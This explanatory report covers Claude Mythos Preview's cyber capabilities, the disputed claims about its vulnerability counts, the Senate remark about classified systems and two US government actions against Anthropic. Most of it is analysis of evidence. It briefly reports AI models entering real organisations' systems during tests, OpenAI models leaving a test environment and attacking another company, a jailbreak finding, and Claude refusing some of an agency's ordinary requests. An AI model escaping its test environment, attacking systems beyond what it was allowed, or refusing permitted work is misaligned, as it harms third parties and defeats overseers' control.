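Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have such models soon, and said that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

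The announcement mixed risk logic with threat logic. Most of it was about faulty software and how to fix it. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, also named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of attacks and presented the model as another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

Project Glasswing was a restricted release that let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could do the same. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had developed better safeguards.

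On the same day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) has a dramatic headline, but it reports that many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting. OODA Loop lists the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo as present. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among the launch partners, could not attend. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, the officials wanted to make sure banks knew of the risks and were defending their systems. Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed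 the model with bank executives that Friday.

Bessent and Powell acted before any outsider had published a test of the model, but they did not rely only on the public announcement, because Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release. They told banks to check their defences, a small request that would have been sensible even if Mythos had turned out to be ordinary, so the meeting is a poor example of an exceptional measure. It probably affected the public debate mainly by making the company's warning look like the government's.

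Six days after the announcement, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described an "industrywide panic". The investor Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic was holding the model back for security reasons or because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. He had some grounds for asking, since the company was limiting customers' use at busy times and the leaked draft had described the model as expensive to run. But Anthropic could easily have had both reasons, because a shortage of computing power would not explain why it gave so much free use to people who fix software.

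### What the British test range measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own tests the following week. The hardest tests used cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network, and taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck among the range's ordinary computers, so AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the industrial equipment.

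The range was an easier target than many real networks. It had no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. In a well-run company, staff might notice the intruder at step 5 and disconnect the machine, preventing the remaining 27 steps. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside them, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

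In another respect the test may have understated the model's ability. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still making progress at that limit.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be due to luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing it, their results would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos's April result.

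Reporters distorted the April results in both directions. AISI had called the model "a step up", but Computing's headline was *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks, which AISI had not tested. Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the model was powerful on isolated tasks but struggled with complex chains of attack, although AISI had seen the larger improvement on those chains. CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported the three complete runs as three runs with an average of 24 steps. All four publications cover technology or security, so general readers were probably even less likely to learn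 what the test involved.

### What a vulnerability count measures

Most people heard about Mythos through a different number, the "thousands" of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability count depends on the model's skill, the amount of code searched, and the money spent searching it. It includes flaws that an attacker could never reach or that would do little damage. It also does not show how many of the flaws anyone could use in an attack, which requires a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

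Critics soon questioned the evidence for the number. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the number relied on just 198 manual reviews. A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, pointed out that the 244-page system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, contained no count of vulnerabilities and no false-positive rate.

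The objection about the 198 reviews is weaker than it sounds. If reviewers check 198 randomly chosen reports and find nine in ten correct, the true share for the whole set is very likely between about 85% and 94%. The sample would be misleading only if someone picked the reports because they looked promising.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a more useful complaint, noting that Anthropic had provided neither false-positive rates nor a comparison with existing automated tools. A tool that reports 5,000 flaws, of which 4,500 are false, makes more work for defenders than it saves, and one that finds 500 real flaws is no breakthrough if an older tool would have found 480 of them. Khlaaf also argued that withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from checking its claims. Another expert quoted with her found the claims "substantial" and did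 not regard the announcement as security theatre.

Anthropic supplied some of the missing figures on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The figures come from the company's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
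| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical flaws patched | 75 |

About 9% of the checked reports were therefore false, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Six outside security firms did most of the checking. Anthropic used the results to estimate that the model had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code. This estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked reports would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones. The update addressed Khlaaf's question about false positives, but not her question about other tools.

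### Why fixing takes longer than finding

The numbers in the last rows of the table fall so sharply because people have to do the work. Someone must reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The software's maintainers then have to write a fix that breaks nothing else, and users have to install it. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already losing time to a flood of worthless AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic product used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

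By custom, whoever finds a flaw gives the developers 90 days before publishing the details, so few patches had come due by 22 May. By then Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", found something "fishy" about the data and objected to having to trust a company that would not release details. The 90-day custom is a good reason to keep quiet about an unpatched flaw, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not say how an older model performed on the same code.

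About five months into the project, the numbers had improved only a little. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger, which marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

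Because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones, Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 91% of its findings were real. But withdrawing a report is much quicker than fixing a flaw, so a high ratio of withdrawals to fixes is expected early on. The 245 withdrawals were 9% of all entries in the ledger, about what Anthropic's figures would predict. That share could still rise, since most of the flaws in the ledger were awaiting a decision.

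His evidence on severity is more damaging. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down faults in their own software, but the outside firms had also lowered many of the model's ratings in May. Any count of "high-severity" flaws based on the model's own ratings is therefore probably much too high.

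### Whether the model was a real advance

Several organisations that used Mythos Preview reported large gains. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that the model had identified, compared with 22 from an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) quoted with amazement Mozilla's account, which mentions other teams feeling "the same vertigo". According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bugs that "couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher". The model's advantage was that it could do such a researcher's work on a huge scale.

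Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and that Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. It also said that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Anthropic sells the model and chose which customers' results to mention.

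The result from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was very different. Garrity recounts that Mythos reported five flaws, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the tools his project already used. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, so there may have been little left to find. But this lends some support to Khlaaf's suspicion, because earlier tools, including AI ones, had apparently already found nearly everything Mythos could.

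Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) is the most careful attempt to weigh the evidence, and it treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 sets of tests into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the tests behind Mythos's lead came from Anthropic or had its support, but AISI's cyber ranges also contributed to the lead.

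Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level. That doesn't prove Mythos was better, because Anthropic had just provided up to $100 million in free use for those searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. One start-up also said that even small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Epoch thought Mythos's real advantages here were that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws were important, both of which matter when checking is the slow part.

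This evidence undercuts some of the early disbelief. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. Such a model would be unlikely to finish a range that Opus 4.6 never finished. In June, Schneier flatly denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. His denial is easier to defend because nobody had run a fair comparison, but without one he could not know that Mythos was no better.

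The public debate concentrated on the weaker part of the case, the "thousands" of flaws. That number is easy to repeat but gives little indication of the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic's testing team in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, said that this skill had worried the team most.

### Practitioners and policymakers

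Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (20 May 2026) reported that many security specialists thought governments had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, described "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called the model "a real technical advance" but said nothing known about how such abilities work in practice justified the response. By then, officials in several countries had met with banks, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models.

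The practitioners started with the backlog of flaws they already had. A researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was deciding which ones to fix and repairing them without breaking anything. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, had made the same point to Quiroz-Gutierrez in April, adding that Mythos did nothing about attackers who trick employees into letting them in. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Reuters that criminals were already completing ransomware attacks in under an hour and that most threats did not involve AI at all. If attackers are succeeding with old methods, their ability to find new flaws may not be what limits them.

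This reasoning holds for now, but the same people gave reasons to worry about the future. The researcher with early access said Mythos found more than earlier models did, with simpler instructions, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Two specialists told Reuters that getting the most out of the model took a lot of computing power and a good harness, and one of them expected that barrier to fall quickly. Lindner thought China would have a similar model within five or six months.

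Practitioners also disagreed among themselves. Three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, warned in a joint report that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who could use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. According to CyberScoop, the report's contributors included Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and Chris Inglis, a former national cyber director. Another 70 security executives edited or reviewed it. Some of the alarm that Evans attributed to policymakers therefore came from his own profession, or from people who had worked in both policy and security.

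Part of the gap arose because people were asking different questions. A security chief wants to know which of 10,000 flaws to fix this week, and a model that finds 10,000 more hardly helps with that. A finance minister wants to know what would happen if every criminal group had such a model next year. Someone can reasonably be calm about the first question and worried about the second, but headlines that present Mythos as either dangerous or hype exclude that view.

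On 11 May, Google announced that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a previously unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a mass scale. Google considered this the first such case. The case confirms that criminals were using AI to find flaws, as Anthropic had warned. But Reuters did not connect the group with Mythos, which suggests that criminals could find them without the model that had caused the alarm.

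### Which warnings held up

Anthropic's prediction that others would soon catch up was right, at least on AISI's range, where GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos's April result by May. This weakened the case for a long restriction. By 22 May maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, so a comparable model was available before most of the flaws were fixed. The head start did help companies such as Mozilla that could fix their own products quickly.

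The warning that models would outpace defenders was right in one sense. Models found flaws much faster than people could fix them, and every unfixed flaw gives attackers a possible way in. The figures from Project Glasswing count flaws and patches, not intrusions, so they can't show whether attackers exploited those flaws faster than before.

There is little sign so far of the severe consequences that Anthropic feared. Epoch AI acknowledged in June that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe, but still expected that making Mythos's abilities widely available would force defenders to patch much faster. A few quiet months are weak evidence either way, because access to the strongest models stayed limited for most of that time and defenders had been warned.

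Access also widened more quickly than the April announcement had implied. Anthropic released a modestly stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, three days before the US government's order on foreign users cut access again. In October, Anthropic opened a three-tier programme that let qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards.

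AISI's question of whether such a model could break into a well-defended network mattered most to the banks, and it is still open. In July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests, but these incidents do not show how the models would fare against a bank with a full security team. Many people thought the question was answered by the claim that Mythos had broken into classified American systems, a claim that IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* traces to a senator's remark in June. AISI's Zero Energy test in December did not answer the question, because that network also had no human defenders.

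## The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and had done so "not in weeks but in hours". His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Ten days later, social media users were sharing the remark as news that the NSA had confirmed a breach, although the NSA had not confirmed one. On 23 June, the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* gave a much narrower account from an unnamed official, who said that the model had found vulnerabilities during a test.

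### Warner's remark

Nobody at the hearing probably knew much about a secret test. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists an open session with witnesses from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute. The NSA sent no witness, so the senators heard a general's private remark secondhand and had nobody to question about it.

Warner was arguing that developers should have to let others test their most advanced models before release. *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, a blog post by Virtual Uncle, quotes him most fully. In it he says "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against relying on voluntary testing by "a less ethical CEO". A blog is a weak source for exact wording, but news reports agree that he was arguing for pre-release testing. His argument is closer to risk logic than to threat logic, since he wanted precautions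 that would apply to every developer and did not ask for a ban on Mythos.

In the quoted sentence, Warner did not mention that the government had agreed to the attack. People who followed the subject closely might have guessed this, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the agency was scanning its own environments for weaknesses, and officials would not say what it had found. But someone who read only Warner's sentence could not have known whether it described a test or a real intrusion.

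### How the quotation became a breach

The Economist quoted Warner accurately on 14 June, in an article about the US government's ban on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. The quotation got little attention for about a week. Over the weekend of 20 and 21 June, social media users rephrased it as "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

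The posts presented Warner's account of what a general had told him as an official announcement by the agency. Virtual Uncle noted that some early posts referred to "classified test systems", a phrase Warner had not used. Others did not mention a test.

News sites altered the claim further. Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, a summary for the news app Inshorts, dropped "almost" from the headline and referred readers to the Russian state broadcaster RT. The Russian portal Mail.ru reported in a headline that the model had hacked the NSA's "secret archives". Black & White Path, in *NSA Director Claims Anthropic’s Mythos Cracked Nearly All Classified Systems in Hours*, placed Warner's remark in a closed-door briefing instead of the open hearing where he made it, which made it sound like a leak.

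IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim, but it also subtly changed what Warner had said. It reported that the model had penetrated nearly every classified system "it was tested against", whereas Warner had said almost all of "our" systems. The outlet's version is more plausible. If the NSA chose ten systems and Mythos got into nine, that version would be right, but Warner's would be a huge exaggeration.

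### The corrections

Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, who wrote the article, replied on X on 21 June that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. He wrote that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". This was an inference, and he did not claim to know which tools or conditions the NSA had used. He said he had included the quotation to give readers a sense of the model's power, and conceded that "it was a mistake not to have added caveats".

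Others objected to the word "confirms". IBTimes UK reported on 22 June that Mike Belshe, who runs the cryptocurrency company BitGo, had called that version of the claim false. The outlet, which had used "Cracked" in a headline the day before, now described the event as an authorised red-team exercise on government networks. Yellow's *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral* reported that security and cryptocurrency executives considered the viral claim a misreading.

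These early corrections turned out to be right that the event was a test, but they had little evidence for it. Straight Arrow cited the International Business Times as its source for calling the event an internal test. The CyberSec Guru's blog post *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* noted that the red-team detail was itself unconfirmed. The public had replaced a false belief with a reasonable guess, which some writers then presented as established.

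Joshi had supposed that the NSA used other tools under particular conditions. On 22 June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* presented this supposition as fact, stating that Mythos "was paired with other defensive tools" in a simulated environment. Nobody had said that the tools were defensive or the environment simulated. The article also dated the test to 11 June, the date of the hearing.

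The Associated Press report was the first to cite an official. The official said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests as part of Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) stressed the difference between finding and exploiting a flaw, and noted that the account came from a single unnamed official.

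| Date | Account | Who vouches for it | Authorised test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Warner at the hearing | Warner, citing Rudd | Not in the quoted sentence | Broke into almost all systems |
| 20–21 June | Viral posts | The NSA, falsely | Usually missing | Breached the NSA |
| 21 June | Mishra | Rudd, citing The Economist | Missing | Broke into all systems (headline) |
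| 21 June | Joshi on X | Joshi, inferring | Implied | Something less than the literal claim |
| 22 June | Tom's Hardware | Warner, citing Rudd | Yes, with an invented date | Breached systems, with the help of other tools |
| 23 June | Associated Press | An unnamed official | Yes | Found vulnerabilities within hours |

Even careful readers of the new report could still believe the earlier account. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* explained that the break-in was controlled, yet introduced Warner as "another witness" to the model's ability to break into protected systems. Warner had repeated what Rudd told him and had not witnessed the test himself.

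Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sources, told Straight Arrow that corrections "often do not go viral" and may not reach the people who believed the original claim. She thinks definite and dramatic wording spreads faster because it provokes an emotional reaction. She was speaking about social media in general and gave no figures for how many people saw the viral posts or Joshi's reply.

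People also drew different lessons from the same claim. Tom's Hardware found that most commenters in a discussion on a Reddit forum for Claude users blamed the government for its poor security. Another large group suspected sensationalism or a marketing stunt by Anthropic, and a minority thought the sceptics were underestimating AI. Claude users do not represent the public, but their comments show that a reader could accept the whole claim and still worry more about the NSA's security than about the model.

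### What remains unknown

The Associated Press report supports the claim that Mythos found flaws quickly, but it neither confirms nor refutes the claim of a break-in. The official said only that finding the flaws within hours did not mean exploiting them within hours. This leaves open the possibility that Mythos exploited some of them later, or that people did so using its findings. Rudd may also have used "broke into" loosely, or Warner may have overstated what he heard.

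The government also has not said whether the agencies tested live systems or copies. Virtual Uncle calls copies the "credible reading" but offers no evidence. The official spoke of vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems, which suggests live ones, but a faithful copy would have the same vulnerabilities. The difference matters because a copy may lack the staff and alarms that protect the real network, as AISI's cyber ranges did. Testers working on a live system might have restricted the model to avoid damage.

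The result also depends on what the testers gave the model. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet. If the NSA started Mythos inside one, the test is weak evidence about the threat from an attacker who must first get in. If the agency also supplied source code, passwords or a map of the network, the test is even weaker evidence about a foreign hacker who has none of these.

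The harness used in this test is also unknown. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA, adapting Mythos to particular operations. The agency may therefore have had a better harness than an ordinary customer would, although nothing connects those engineers to the test.

The lack of a comparison also makes it hard to know how much of the result to credit to Mythos. Warner's "not in weeks" suggests that other methods take weeks, but he did not say which methods, or whether "hours" meant the time for each system or for all of them. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". They may be right that the NSA could have found many of the same flaws with another model.

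The NSA has an obvious reason not to publish the weaknesses in its own networks. But it could probably have said, without helping an attacker, whether it tested copies of those networks and whether the model started inside them. The public would have learned more from those two facts than from Warner's sentence.

His warning still has some basis. The head of the NSA was in a position to know the result, and a second official confirmed that the model had quickly found real vulnerabilities. If the agencies fixed them, the exercise did what Project Glasswing was meant to do. The evidence also supports Warner's conclusion that someone should test such models before release, even if Mythos only found flaws and never used them.

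### The claim as a defence of the export ban

The Commerce Department issued its order against foreign users on 12 June, the day after the hearing. It covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited model that Anthropic had released to the public. The government gave little public explanation at the time, and when Warner's remark went viral, several writers used it to explain the order.

TechSpot's headline said that the break-in "would explain the ban". Tom's Hardware wrote that the quotation "now appears to supply the missing context" and dated the test to 11 June, which made the order look like an immediate reaction. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) said in its headline that the government had restricted the model "after troubling discovery". The article drew on the Associated Press, which had mentioned both events without saying that one caused the other.

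The blog Virtual Uncle went further than the other articles. It corrected the viral claim, then argued that the test "recasts the whole ban". It reasoned that the government's real concern must have been the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, because a company can't fix that as it could a jailbreak. None of these articles quotes an official who gave the test as a reason for the order.

Other evidence suggests that a jailbreak prompted the order. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in Fable 5. The NSA had access to Mythos by April, and Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June, so the agencies probably tested the earlier Mythos Preview. IBTimes UK reported that some American partners kept their access to that model after the order. The government lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, although the models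 could presumably still find flaws as well as before.

The two explanations are compatible. Officials who knew how quickly Mythos had found flaws in their own systems might well have worried more about a jailbreak in a public model built on the same technology, and that would be a sensible reason to act quickly. But this reasoning is inferred, and writers who offered the test as the explanation gave the government a stronger case than it had made publicly.

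Warner did not repeat the claim in a letter to the administration on 4 August, which he signed with four other Democratic senators (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators attributed the June order to "an undisclosed national security concern later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". Their "dramatic example" of the risks of advanced models was the July incident in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked another company.

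The omission does not amount to a retraction. The senators were criticising the order as opaque and unpredictable, and mentioning that Mythos had reportedly broken into classified systems would have helped the order's defenders. Warner may also have decided to say less about a classified test. None of the June reports quotes another member of Congress repeating the claim after the Associated Press published its account, so it seems to have circulated mainly in the press and on social media. In their letter, the senators asked the administration how it would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks" and fixable vulnerabilities from capabilities that create unacceptable risk, a distinction that most articles about the ban had blurred.

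## Two US government orders against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against Anthropic, for almost opposite reasons. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to remove two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer models because someone had reportedly found a way around the models' limits. The two orders can be consistent, since a government may want its own forces to have a powerful tool without restrictions and everyone else to face strict ones. But someone could conclude from the March news alone that Anthropic's models were unreliable, or from the June news alone that they were too powerful.

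### The quarrel over weapons and surveillance

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms of use allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had accepted those limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and again in July 2025, when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

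That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

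Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on X and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, including non-military business. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

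### What the label means in law

The laws on supply-chain risk deal mainly with tampering. A typical case would be a foreign intelligence service hiding a backdoor in a network router before the Pentagon buys it. After senators worried in 2010 about the globalisation of the computer industry, Congress gave the defence secretary the power, now known as Section 3252, to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. In 2012 the Pentagon said the danger came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

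The government normally reserves the label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a more typical target. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) treats the government's restrictions on DeepSeek as part of a growing use of supply-chain powers.

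Hegseth also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers anyone who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, in San Francisco and in Washington.

### What the designation said about Claude's safety

The Pentagon's technical case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as the company added new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

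The government failed to defend these claims in the San Francisco lawsuit. It did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

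Michael's own account of how the danger grew is also about the company, not faults in its software. He wrote that the danger increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic raised the only serious doubt about whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon treated the company's refusal to set that doubt aside as the risk.

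### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's position makes more sense as a worry about future versions of Claude. Anthropic limits its models through terms of use, which it had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems, and through training, which affects how a model behaves wherever it is used. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that removing the limits would contradict its deeply held values. A company with such convictions could train the next Claude to refuse some lawful military tasks, and officers might find out only in combat, because testers can't try every situation that comes up in a war.

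There was a mild precedent in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Michael also declared that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If he remembered correctly, an elected government would have needed a private company's permission in the middle of an operation.

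The Pentagon could have avoided the dispute by cancelling its contract and buying from another company, but that would not have removed Claude from products that contractors build with it. This is the best reason for doing more than cancelling. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael arguing on CNBC in November that Anthropic was a risk to the supply chain if weapons makers could not use Claude for their work. He listed battlefield management and weapons development among the forbidden uses, a wider list than the two limits at issue in February.

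The Pentagon could have told contractors not to use Claude in particular systems. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures he had considered. A ban on all business with Anthropic would also have stopped a missile manufacturer from using Claude for unrelated work, such as writing a staff newsletter.

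### Two courts and two answers

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not meet the definition in Section 3252.

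Lin's evidence was mostly what officials did. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Some of this behaviour is less contradictory than Lin suggests, because an official could value Claude highly and still think it unsafe to depend on with the limits in place, but it is much harder to reconcile with a fear of deliberate sabotage.

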